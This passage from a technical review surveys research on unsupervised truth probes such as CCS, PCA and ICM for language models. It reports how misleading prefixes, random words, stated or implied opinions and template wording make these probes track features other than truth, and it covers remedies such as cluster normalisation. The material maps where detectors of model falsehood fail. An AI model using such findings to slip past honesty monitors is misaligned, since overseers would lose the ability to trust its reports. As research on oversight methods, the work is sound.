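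For each of the four models analysed, at least one addition to the prompt cut zero-shot accuracy by more than 25 points, to below 50%. The probes usually lost accuracy too, but less. Probes trained with labels did better than CCS, and both mostly stayed above chance. CCS was most stable on T5 and UnifiedQA, the two encoder-decoder models.

Putting "What is the incorrect answer?" in front of the prompt lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 85% to 27%, but lowered CCS accuracy only from 81% to 80%. Across all four additions, UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy was at most 55%, while CCS accuracy was at least 67%.

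The researchers also counted how often the CCS probe and UnifiedQA's answer disagreed. On clean prompts, they disagreed on 24% of questions, and the probe was right in 51% of those cases, which is about chance. When the prompt began with the question about the incorrect answer, they disagreed on 70% of questions and the probe was right in 86% of those cases, so the probe was right and the model wrong on about 60% of all questions. Under each of the altered prompts, the probe was right in more than 71% of disagreements. Based on these results, the researchers proposed that CCS could serve as a falsehood detector for UnifiedQA. Disagreement did not rise nearly as much in any other model.

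Some disagreement between CCS and a model's own answers is normal even when the prompt isn't meant to mislead the model. In *Filtering Out Unreliable Language Model Outputs Using Contrast-Consistent Search*, Byun and Baker found that CCS and RoBERTa's answers differed on 11% of film reviews and 18% of Amazon reviews under clean prompts. The number of false alarms this disagreement would cause depends on how often a model states falsehoods.

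### What the added texts asked for

UnifiedQA may have been following instructions in this experiment rather than stating falsehoods. If a prompt shows a positive review and asks for the incorrect answer, a model that answers "negative" has done what the prompt asked. UnifiedQA's 27% accuracy on the original question means that it gave the incorrect answer 73% of the time, as requested. It was trained specifically to answer questions, and the researchers note that this makes it sensitive to any question in its prompt.

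Their explanation for the probe's stability is that it responds to the part of the activation that most resembles its training data, so the added text doesn't affect it. That may be right, but this stability is only useful when the added text is irrelevant. A probe unaffected by "What is the incorrect answer?" might also be unaffected by a legitimate change to the question.

The other two additions contain no false statements either. If the choices are "positive" and "negative", it is true that one of them is "negative", regardless of the review. Naming the right answer lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy to 55% or less, so this text, like the 2022 prefix, reduced accuracy without being false.

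Naming the wrong answer in the prompt had the worst effect on DeBERTa, where every method's accuracy fell below 31%. Random errors would leave accuracy near 50%, so the probes must have picked the named answer on most questions. The probes trained with labels failed too, so a lack of labels can't explain the failure.

The toy model from the previous section shows how this can happen. If the prompt always names the wrong answer, an answer agrees with the prompt exactly when it is false. A probe trained on clean prompts may give some weight to the direction that represents agreement, since nothing in its training data penalises this. Once the prompt names an answer, the agreement term can outweigh the truth term and reverse the probe's classification.

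### Why GPT-J's results say little

GPT-J was the only decoder-only model in either experiment. In 2022, its zero-shot accuracy rose with the prefix, and its CCS accuracy fell by half a point. In the 2023 follow-up, its zero-shot accuracy was 52.4% on clean prompts and hardly changed on altered ones, so the researchers left it out of their analysis. These results don't show that GPT-J is robust to misleading prompts, because a prompt can't mislead a model about questions it already can't answer.

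Even a misleading prompt that reversed every answer would have lowered GPT-J's accuracy by less than five points, from 52.4% to 47.6%. Reversing every answer changes an accuracy of a to 1 − a, so such a prompt would have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 85% to 15%.

Wrongly labelled examples can mislead GPT-J on tasks it can do. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave it examples from the same task as the question, such as sentences labelled with their sentiment. The labels were either right or consistently wrong, with every example of a given class having the same false label. Averaged over 14 classification datasets, GPT-J's accuracy was 65.5% with right labels and 37.4% with wrong ones. Wrong labels from the task itself evidently mislead a model far more than absurd answers to unrelated questions. When there were more than two possible labels, GPT-J increasingly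 chose the wrong label that the examples had taught, so it was copying the pattern and not just getting confused.

GPT-J's weak baseline isn't typical of decoder-only models either. With ordinary prompts on Llama-2-7B, Schouten and Bloem found that CCS was 100% accurate on simple comparisons, 99% on Spanish–English translations and 93% on Amazon reviews. It stayed near chance on RTE, which tests whether one passage follows from another. The first three datasets would therefore suit a test of misleading prompts on Llama-2-7B, provided the model itself can also answer the questions.

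Decoder-only models have no separate encoder, which is a further reason not to rely on the encoder results. In these models, a misleading prefix affects both the model's answer and the activation that the probe reads, through the same layers. The probe doesn't simply read the model's choice, because it reads one step later, after the researcher has supplied "Yes" or "No". If the UnifiedQA results apply to these models, the better comparison is its decoder, where CCS lost 7.5 points.

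### Right answers in the middle layers

A probe can read a decoder-only model's earlier layers instead of its last one. Halawi and colleagues examined these layers without training a probe. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activation at an intermediate layer. This shows which answer the model would give if it skipped the remaining layers.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels in the examples were right or wrong. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged sharply between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy tended to rise with right labels and fall with wrong ones. The same thing happened in Llama-2-7B between layers 13 and 17. With wrong labels, stopping at layer 19 gave better answers than the full model on all 14 datasets.

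Part of the cause was a few attention heads in the later layers. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another, and these ones picked up the labels of earlier examples of the same class and made the model more likely to repeat them. When Halawi and colleagues disabled five of them in GPT-J, the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong labels shrank by 39% on average, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were right.

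This is encouraging for probes on decoder-only models, because it means that much of the harm from wrong examples occurs late in the network. But the earlier layers are also affected. Disabling everything after layer 16 of GPT-J raised accuracy under wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, which recovers only a little over a third of the loss. The logit lens uses the model's own output step, while CCS has to search for a direction. The logit lens results therefore show that better answers are present in the middle layers, but not whether CCS would find them.

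### Later tests on capable decoder-only models

No published study appears to have repeated the 2022 prefix test with CCS on a decoder-only model that answers the questions well. Such a study would need a prompt that clearly lowers the model's accuracy. It would also need to train a CCS probe and a labelled probe on the same activations, and to train on clean prompts as well as misleading ones, because the 2022 and 2023 experiments differed in which prompts they used for training. Several later experiments meet some of these requirements.

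EleutherAI, an open language model research group, began a project in 2023 to make CCS more robust. Its method extends PCA on contrast differences with a term that rewards giving paraphrases the same score, and it can also use labels. The group tested the method on models fine-tuned to make errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared, which is a different problem from a misleading prefix. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for the original PCA-based method. The group called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

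The most favourable evidence comes from a much larger model. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to judge which of two texts was better. Their contrast pairs ended in "1" or "2", for the first or second text, and they applied PCA to the differences without labels. They also tested LLMBar, a benchmark that includes items designed to induce wrong judgements. Direct prompting, PCA and labelled probes all lost accuracy on these items, but both kinds of probe lost significantly less than prompting.

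By default, Maiya and colleagues read activations after the decoder's last block, so label-free probes can apparently do better than a misled model's output even at the end of the network. Their test is only loosely comparable to the 2022 test, because the misleading material was part of the items to be judged and the right answer was a judgement of quality rather than a fact. The label-free probe had also beaten prompting on ordinary datasets for every model but the smallest, so some of its lead on LLMBar may not come from resisting misleading text.

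Probes trained on labelled data can also be robust to false examples in the prompt. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with solved examples in the prompt. The probes did almost equally well whether all the examples were correct or some were wrong. Their outputs seem to have depended mainly on the final question and answer. This suggests that false examples needn't disturb the truth direction in a decoder-only model, but a label-free method still has to find that direction.

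The experiment closest to a test of CCS suggests the opposite. Lampinen and colleagues trained CCS on the middle layer of Gemma 3 27B, using general yes-or-no questions. Each question appeared both on its own and after a short exchange in which the model's replies were deliberately false. They repeated the training 100 times and kept the 70 probes that were at least 90% accurate on held-out general facts. They then placed one of two long conversations before the questions. In one, the model's replies gradually came to endorse the spiritual power of chakras and ended with the claim that it was a god. In the other, the replies were about the model's own consciousness.

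After the chakra conversation, Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%. The CCS probes' accuracy on these questions was generally near or below chance. Gemma still answered 95% of general fact questions correctly after either conversation, but the CCS probes often did worse than chance on them. This is the reverse of the UnifiedQA result, because here the added text made the probes less accurate while the model still answered correctly.

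Directions that Lampinen and colleagues trained with labels kept true and false answers in roughly the right order on general facts throughout both conversations, so the failure on those questions came from the direction CCS had found. On questions about the subject of the conversation, the labelled directions also reversed, which suggests that the model's activations had changed in a way that training with labels on general questions doesn't fix.

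Model size may matter too. With labelled directions, the reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Lampinen and colleagues caution that the smallest model may simply be worse at using context. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, so even a small decoder-only model with a better baseline might have behaved differently from larger ones.

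## Prompts that add an irrelevant word or someone's opinion

A label-free probe can fail even when the prompt doesn't mislead the model, if the added text introduces a feature more prominent than truth and the probe finds that instead. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding a random word to each prompt, then a character's stated opinion, and finally a character whose opinion the model had to infer.

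They used Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. The questions came from three datasets: film reviews to classify as positive or negative (IMDb), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and passages to sort into one of two topics (DBpedia). They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, not only the one with the lowest loss.

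In the first two of these experiments, the added text varied randomly from question to question, unlike the misleading prefix of 2022. The probes were trained on the altered prompts.

### A random word

The standard prompt gives a film review and ends by calling its sentiment "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added a word after a full stop: "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Both halves of a contrast pair got the same word.

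All the label-free methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to about 50% when it was added. PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead. CCS gave mixed results, with a substantial number of seeds producing probes that identified the word 100% of the time. The CCS runs differed only in their starting weights, so whether a researcher who trained a single probe found the word would have depended on luck.

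The reviews still formed visible groups by sentiment when plotted along the top three principal components, but the groups for the two words were further apart. The layout of the prompt probably contributed to this, because the probe uses the activation at the last token, which in this experiment belongs to the distracting word.

The effect was weaker where truth was more prominent. On DBpedia, PCA and k-means still found the right topic on Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. T5-11B gave results like Chinchilla's on film reviews and BoolQ, though with lower accuracy. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, but some of its CCS probes still found the word.

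The researchers acknowledge that real datasets are unlikely to contain such a blatant distractor. Milder changes have had much smaller effects. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the claim that the first was better. When they added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution at random, the accuracy of most methods changed by less than 5 percentage points. Changing the tense of one solution changed accuracy by less than 2 points for most methods.

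But a large distractor can also arise by accident. In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objectively right answer, to see whether probes would be less confident about the opinions. CCS instead separated the examples by the dataset they came from. The researchers admit that this mixture is unrealistic.

### A stated opinion

The second experiment replaced the random word with someone's opinion, which a real prompt might contain. The prompt introduces Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gives the review and adds "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again chosen at random. Finally, it asks "What do you think?" and ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

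On Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the review's sentiment. CCS no longer varied much between seeds. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar pattern on the other two datasets and on T5-11B.

Mentioning Alice's view once was enough to make the probes follow it in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but not in T5-FLAN-XXL, so the researchers repeated the opinion up to seven times in slightly different words, such as "She says it's clearly positive". With enough repetition, T5-FLAN-XXL's probes also followed Alice's view, although CCS still varied between seeds. The researchers suspect that instruction training made the model more robust. This is plausible because T5-11B is the same model without that training, but the evidence is only one comparison.

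Choosing a different layer didn't solve the problem. In Chinchilla, probes at all the layers tested tended to predict Alice's view, despite the evidence in the previous section that misleading text does less harm in the middle of a network than at the end.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* later repeated the test on six smaller decoder-only models, with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. Alice's opinion often distracted the probes, but less than it had in Chinchilla. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged only 56% accuracy on sentiment, yet few of the probes had learned Alice's opinion. Low accuracy on the original question therefore doesn't prove that a probe has found the distractor, because the added text may just have made CCS's search less reliable.

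Canavan and colleagues found a similar problem in their mathematics test. They added a sentence in which an unsure speaker reports that a professor gave a particular answer, chosen at random from the two solutions. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy, a much larger drop than changes in punctuation or tense had caused.

### An implied opinion

In the third experiment, Alice gives no opinion on the question the probe has to answer. The prompt has three solved examples in which she chooses the topic of a passage. In the altered version, she answers wrongly whenever the right topic is "company" because, according to the prompt, she is an anti-capitalist who avoids the word. A fourth passage follows, and the text ends with Alice choosing option 1 or option 2.

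Farquhar and colleagues used only the half of the test passages that were not about companies to decide which end of each probe's direction meant "true". If they had used all the passages, they might have reversed a probe that followed Alice's opinion and hidden the effect.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for passages about companies but classified the other passages well. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic for both kinds of passage. But the altered prompt made companies stand out more from other topics in the activations, so the researchers argue that these methods were also at risk of the same error.

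The result has not carried over to other models. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes were accurate under both prompts. T5-11B's probes did much better on companies than on other topics under both prompts, apparently because they had mostly learned to detect companies. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports failing to reproduce the effect on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes stayed accurate, and none consistently gave Alice's answer on companies. The paper suggests that Mistral-7B may be too small to represent Alice's bias as clearly as Chinchilla-70B does.

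However, the models' own answers changed. The table compares their zero-shot accuracy on the actual topic with PCA's accuracy on Mistral-7B.

| | Companies, ordinary examples | Companies, Alice biased | Other topics, ordinary examples | Other topics, Alice biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, zero-shot | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B, zero-shot | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
| Phi-2, zero-shot | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |
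| Mistral-7B, PCA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

This result comes close to the test missing from the previous section. Mistral-7B is a decoder-only model that answers these questions well under an ordinary prompt. The altered prompt made most of its answers about companies wrong, yet a label-free probe classified all the passages about companies correctly. However, the probe was trained on the altered prompts, so the result doesn't show that a probe trained on ordinary text would do the same. The model also wasn't stating a falsehood, because the prompt called for Alice's answer rather than the true topic.

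### What the probes responded to

As an earlier section mentioned, a probe in the stated-opinion test could succeed by checking whether Alice's word matched the final word. The experiments therefore don't establish that these probes found Alice's beliefs.

The professor experiment makes the simplest version of this explanation less likely. The professor gives a number, while the contrast pair ends in "True" or "False", so no word in the opinion matches the final word. The activations have to connect the professor's number with one of the two solutions, and that solution with the claim. But the model could make these connections by comparing the numbers in the text, without representing what the professor believes.

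A separate problem is that Alice's answer may be the correct way to complete the sentence. In the implied-opinion test, the text ends with a statement about what Alice says, not about the topic. If she always avoids "company", it is true that she chooses the other option. The Chinchilla probes whose outputs matched her answers may therefore have classified this sentence correctly, although they got the topic wrong. The stated-opinion prompt, which explains that everyone agrees with Alice and then ends with "I think", has a weaker form of the same ambiguity.

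This ambiguity doesn't explain the random-word result, because "Banana" has no bearing on whether a review is positive, however the prompt is interpreted. That experiment is therefore the clearest evidence that a label-free method can find something other than truth. The opinion experiments are more relevant to practice, but whether some of the probe's apparent errors count as errors depends on which statement it is supposed to judge.

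### How many truth-like features there are

Each experiment added one feature to the prompts that a probe could find instead of truth. Burns, the lead author of the CCS paper, made the 2022 proposal mentioned earlier to list a model's few truth-like features and pick out the right one. Burns argued that a model might represent both what people would say and what is true, but would rarely benefit from working out what a particular person thinks unless the prompt mentioned that person.

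On this view, researchers could train one probe, look for another whose answers were uncorrelated with the first, and repeat this to build a list of candidates. Burns guessed that the list would usually contain two to eight. Questions that only the model could answer might then separate its knowledge from human opinion, because a probe for human opinion should give uncertain answers to them, while a probe for the model's knowledge should give confident ones.

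Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because predicting text rewards a model for representing many people's beliefs. They also argue that some of these representations may appear only under particular prompts, so a search under one prompt could miss them. And a capable model may simulate speakers who are as well informed as it is. Such a speaker would also be confident on hard questions, so confidence wouldn't distinguish the speaker's beliefs from the model's own.

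The Alice experiments don't settle this disagreement, because Burns's argument allows for viewpoints that the prompt introduces, and every altered prompt introduces Alice. A probe that found some group's beliefs without the prompt mentioning that group would be better evidence for a long list. The DeepMind team that ran the experiments looked for something similar, using claims in which a political stance went together with mistaken beliefs. They couldn't show that CCS found those beliefs, and the probes were mostly inaccurate and inconsistent. They still think their hypothesis is probably right, but for now it rests on an argument about what would help a model predict text.

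Even a short list would require a reliable way to choose from it. In a talk about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues suggested looking beyond consistency to whether a network represents truth in a structurally different way from other features. This would require a much better understanding of the network's internal workings than a probe provides.

### Cluster normalisation

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes a remedy that changes how the activations are centred. For each contrast pair, the difference is the activation of the "positive" text minus that of the "negative" text. In the random-word example, m₁ is the average difference for "Banana" prompts and m₂ is the average for "Shed" prompts.

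With equal numbers of each, ordinary centring removes the overall average, (m₁ + m₂)/2. What remains is

for "Banana": (m₁ − m₂)/2 + the truth term,

for "Shed": −(m₁ − m₂)/2 + the truth term.

If m₁ and m₂ are far enough apart, the direction of greatest variance identifies the word. Centring each group separately removes m₁ from one and m₂ from the other, and only the truth term is left. (The truth term may itself differ somewhat between the groups, and the method doesn't correct for that.)

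The method must find the groups without information about what distinguishes them. It averages the two activations in each pair, then applies HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points without needing the number of groups in advance. Truth has opposite signs in the two activations, so averaging should cancel it out and keep it from influencing the groups. In the earlier toy model, only the opinion term c·o·u₂ would remain. This term had no effect on PCA, but here it separates the prompts by opinion.

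On Mistral-7B, the method helped most with random words:

| Added text | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | PCA | PCA with cluster normalisation | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The labelled probes show that the activations still contained the right answers, so ordinary CCS and PCA failed because their search missed them. Cluster normalisation recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases, but barely improved PCA when Alice stated her opinion. It usually helped on the other five models too, though it made the probes worse on Phi-2 in the stated-opinion test.

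Canavan and colleagues tried the method on their mathematics problems with the professor's opinion and found no appreciable improvement for CCS or PCA. This may be because the averaged activations do not form groups that correspond to the distractor. The professor's answer is a different number for each problem, and which solution it supports depends on the rest of the prompt. Alice's opinion, by contrast, is always one of two fixed sentences, which should produce two clear groups.

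Cluster normalisation should also work less well when the distractor is informative. Suppose Alice is right 90% of the time. Then 90% of the reviews she calls positive really are positive, so centring that group removes most of the truth term along with her opinion. Only 36% of the truth term's variance would remain, by the formula given earlier for unbalanced answers. In the published tests, Alice was right no more often than chance, which is the easiest case for the method, and real experts usually do better than that.

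### Richer forms of consistency

Another approach is to look for answers that fit together across many questions, not just within each contrast pair. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* presents this as a solution to the problem that Farquhar and colleagues identified. Its method, ICM, works with the model's output probabilities instead of a probe. It searches for a set of labels with a high value of

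α × Σ log P(label | question, all the other labelled questions) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how easily the model can infer each label from the rest. The second part penalises simple contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct.

ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It repeatedly picks a question, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and fixes any contradictions. It always keeps changes that improve the score and sometimes keeps changes that don't, which helps it escape a poor set of labels. On mathematics solutions and TruthfulQA, models trained on the resulting labels were only about one percentage point less accurate than models trained on correct ones.

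As with CCS, logical consistency doesn't seem to account for most of the performance. Removing the contradiction penalty made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. But the penalty was essential for comparisons between chatbot responses, because without it the search almost always gave every example the same label.

Mutual predictability is a stricter requirement than the CCS loss, since random labels would fail it, but labels that copy a stated opinion can still meet it. Suppose 100 film reviews are each followed by Alice's view. If all the labels copy Alice, the model might give each one a probability of 0.99, and the logarithms would sum to about −1. If the labels are correct, the model might give each one a probability of 0.9, for a sum of about −10.5. Alice's answers would therefore get a higher ICM score because they are easier to predict. The contradiction penalty wouldn't help,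 since Alice doesn't contradict herself.

A theoretical account leads to the same concern. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling as ways of making a model's behaviour more coherent. It shows that the most coherent behaviour is the one with the shortest description, as measured by the pretrained model. This gives a reason to expect good results when the truth is simple for the model to describe. But "agree with Alice" is also a very short description, so these methods could favour agreement with Alice over the truth.

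Canavan and colleagues tested this kind of method on data where truth wasn't the most prominent feature. ICM takes a lot of compute, so they used a substitute that takes less and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. The substitute puts the model's own predictions into the prompt as examples, asks for new predictions, and repeats the process. It was among the methods that failed on the political claims described earlier.

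The substitute did better on comments from news sites, where the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. The labels from all the other label-free methods matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better, but the substitute's labels matched explicitness more closely. This suggests that using the model's predictions across many examples can sometimes help the labels follow the question in the prompt.

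The same researchers tried two further remedies. One combined up to 256 random probes or principal components, reversing any that disagreed with the majority so that they wouldn't cancel out. The other added supervision from an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, for which correct labels are easy to produce. Both sometimes improved on the standard methods, but neither was reliable across distractors.

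## Ordinary changes of wording

Every probe experiment needs a prompt template, and several may suit the same question equally well. For example, a prompt may end with "Is this answer true or false?" or "Is this answer correct?". Without labels, a researcher can't test which one works better, so it matters how much the results depend on the choice.

### Spread across templates

Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 templates for each dataset. They measured accuracy under each template and calculated the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical template's accuracy lies from the average. The table gives these standard deviations in percentage points, averaged over the datasets.

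| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA on contrast differences | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 6.2 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| DeBERTa | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-J | 5.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| T5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| UnifiedQA | 7.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Average of the five | 6.1 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| T0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 2.1 |

CCS accuracy varied about half as much as zero-shot accuracy, both on average and on GPT-J. On T0, however, zero-shot accuracy varied less than CCS accuracy. Burns and colleagues adapted their templates from the work of T0's developers, so T0's training data probably included similar wordings.

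A standard deviation of 3.2 points for CCS still allows large differences between templates. If nine templates had normally distributed accuracies, the best would beat the worst by about three standard deviations, which is nearly 10 points for CCS and 18 for zero-shot answers. Some of this difference is due to chance. An accuracy of 70% on 400 test questions has a standard error of 2.3 points, although the error partly cancels out if every template contains the same questions. Probes trained with labels also varied by 2.4 points, so some templates may make the answer harder to read from the activations.

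The separate normalisation of each template, described earlier, also narrowed the spread for CCS. Suppose that template T adds a fixed vector v_T to every activation:

x = v_T + t·u,

where u is the truth direction and t is +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. Subtracting the template's average removes v_T, however large it is, so a template effect of this kind can't lower CCS accuracy. Calibration, the closest equivalent for zero-shot answers, reduced their average spread only from 6.9 points to 6.1.

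Reporting the better of the two readings of each direction may have narrowed the spread further. Suppose a weak probe is 40%, 45%, 55% and 60% accurate under four templates, a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Choosing the better reading for each template separately changes these figures to 60%, 55%, 55% and 60%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. This choice keeps the probe's accuracy at 50% or above, while zero-shot accuracy has no such floor. The floor could partly explain the small spread on GPT-J, where CCS accuracy was low, but it can't explain the result on UnifiedQA, where CCS accuracy was well above 50%.

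Burns and colleagues also trained CCS on one template and tested it on all the others. It often did well, although they had used labels to pick the template with the highest zero-shot accuracy. Directions also transferred between datasets, which differ in both task and wording. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly more than the 71.2% that CCS averaged when trained and tested on the same dataset. So one direction can work for many wordings, at least when the researcher has a batch of questions in the new wording to normalise.

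### Three wordings of TruthfulQA

Farquhar and colleagues got a less favourable result with the three wordings of TruthfulQA mentioned earlier. The default wording gives a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and ends with "True" or "False". The "literal" wording adds an instruction before this to take each question literally, avoid common myths, and decline to comment unless certain. The "professor" wording presents the same instruction as one given to a Professor Smith.

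The instruction came from the TruthfulQA paper, which found that it made models' written answers more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues copied it word for word so that they would test a prompt people might really use, rather than one written to produce a particular result.

On Chinchilla-70B, all the label-free methods did worse with the default wording than with the other two, and the difference was largest for PCA and k-means. In plots of the activations along the top three principal components, true and false answers formed no visible groups under the default wording but began to separate under the other two. The literal wording helped without mentioning a professor, so the improvement didn't depend on introducing a character.

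A researcher without labels would have had no good reason to expect this, because the default wording is the simplest of the three and comparing CCS losses wouldn't reliably identify the best template.

The instruction may affect which answer counts as right, although Farquhar and colleagues describe it as irrelevant to what the model knows. If someone asks what happens when you break a mirror, "seven years of bad luck" correctly describes the superstition but is false as a claim about the world. The instruction rules out treating the answer as a description of the superstition. Some of the gain may therefore come from a clearer question, though the default wording also asks directly whether the answer is true.

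The results also don't show whether the default wording made the right answers unreadable or only less prominent. A probe trained with labels could normally settle this, but Farquhar and colleagues report such a probe's accuracy on the questions it was trained on, and it may have memorised the answers.

Wording had a less consistent effect in the other models. T5-11B mostly performed at chance whatever the wording, so it had little accuracy to lose. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the differences were less systematic, although k-means did clearly better with the professor wording.

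Training on several templates at once, as Burns and colleagues had done, made little difference. On BoolQ, a single template was slightly worse than several for both Chinchilla and T5-11B. A single template was slightly better on DBpedia with T5-11B and on film reviews with Chinchilla, where results also varied less between random starts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used one template in their main experiments.

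### Why both results can hold

The 2022 result shows only that CCS was less sensitive to the template than the models' own answers were. CCS could still have been quite sensitive to it. The result is also an average over ten datasets, so the effect on any one of them could have been large. TruthfulQA was not among the ten.

TruthfulQA is also the kind of dataset where wording should matter most. In the earlier toy model, PCA fails abruptly when another feature has more variance than truth. On an easy dataset such as film reviews, truth exceeds the other features by a wide margin, so a new template can weaken it without changing the result. On questions that invite misconceptions, the margin may be small or negative, and a single instruction could determine which feature PCA finds. The plots of Chinchilla's activations are consistent with this.

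The difference in training may also matter. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a new probe for each wording. If the truth direction changes with the wording, this should make accuracy less dependent on the template, because each probe can learn the new direction. But separate probes can also learn a different feature under each wording, which a single shared probe can't do.

### How the direction moves

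Accuracy alone doesn't show whether two wordings lead to the same direction. Poulis and colleagues compared directions from probes trained with labels on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The direction for bare statements about cities was almost at right angles to the direction for the same statements in a prompt containing the question "Is the following correct?"

In early and middle layers, the similarity was low for every task tested. In the last layers, it rose for arithmetic and for counting tasks such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". By contrast, the direction changed little between prompts that asked if a statement was correct, asked for "TRUE or FALSE", or asked whether the model was able to evaluate the statement.

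However, all these instructions also added "Answer:" after the statement. Control experiments by Poulis and colleagues suggest that this ending caused much of the change.

| Text before the statement | Text after it | Similarity to the direction for the bare statement |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | low, and near zero for simple facts |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | almost the same as with the colon |
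| "Is the following correct?" | nothing | high |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | low in most layers, but higher than in the first row |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | low in most layers, but higher than in the first row |

Adding the question alone hardly changed the direction, while adding "Answer:" changed it a lot, even after a meaningless sentence. Adding both changed it the most. A likely reason is that the probe reads the activation at the last token, where a decoder-only model predicts the next one. After a bare statement, the next token could begin almost any sentence, but after "Answer:" it should be a verdict. The shared ending may also partly explain why different instructions gave similar directions.

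Roger's series of orthogonal probes showed that many directions at right angles can classify the same texts well, so a right angle between two directions doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents truth in two ways. Testing a probe on the other template is more informative. In this test, arithmetic probes lost some accuracy but held up better than the probes for simple facts described earlier. Probes for the counting tasks did much worse at most layers.

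Instructions also helped probes transfer between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on bare sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96, which rose to 1.0 when the prompts asked for a judgement. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly without an instruction, but reached 0.96 with one. Transfer under the two control sentences looked much the same as with no instruction, so "Answer:" wasn't enough to produce this gain. Asking the model to judge correctness therefore seems to bring its representations of different tasks closer together, even though it moves them away from those for bare statements.

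The pattern depends on the model family. In Gemma 2, instructions improved transfer to simple facts mainly from counting tasks, not from arithmetic. In all four models, probes trained on simple facts did poorly on counting, whatever the instruction. The largest of these models has about 9 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to larger ones.

### What labels can fix

These probes depended on the prompt even though they were trained with labels. An unsupervised probe has to overcome this dependence and also find the direction without labels.

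Training on several templates at once can help, but it may help a labelled probe more than a label-free one. Suppose the truth directions u₁ and u₂ for two templates are at right angles, and the truth term is equally large in both. A probe along u₁ + u₂ classifies both templates correctly, since after scaling to length 1 it captures 71% of the truth term in each. A probe along u₁ − u₂ classifies every question correctly in the first template and incorrectly in the second. Training with labels rules out the second probe. The corrected CCS loss and the variance that PCA maximises are the same for both probes, so neither method favours the first.

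A method could distinguish the two if its input marked which texts were rewordings of the same question, because u₁ − u₂ gives a question and its rewording opposite answers. EleutherAI's extension of PCA uses this idea, but the tests described earlier concerned a different problem.

Truth directions in real models can also be closer together than this. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained with labels on plain statements worked on questions paired with answers, a very different format. With Llama-3.1-8B, they generally had higher AUROC on MMLU exam questions than probes trained on MMLU itself. Their training set covered six topics and included both affirmative and negated statements, which may have kept the probes from relying on the form of any one sentence.

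These probes were also useful on a second set of questions, from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Llama-3.1-8B gave 20 answers to each question, and 55% of the answers were correct. A probe classified four-fifths of the answers as true, and 64% of those were correct, so keeping only those answers removed some errors but left many.

### Typos, word order and translation

If new wording moves the truth direction, a researcher can retrain the probe on that wording to follow it. Retraining doesn't help if the new wording makes true and false statements harder to separate. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by both training and testing labelled probes on altered text.

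They used ten decoder-only models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with four sets of questions or statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated the text into French and Spanish, and negated it. To compare such different changes, they measured how unexpected each text was to the model, using perplexity:

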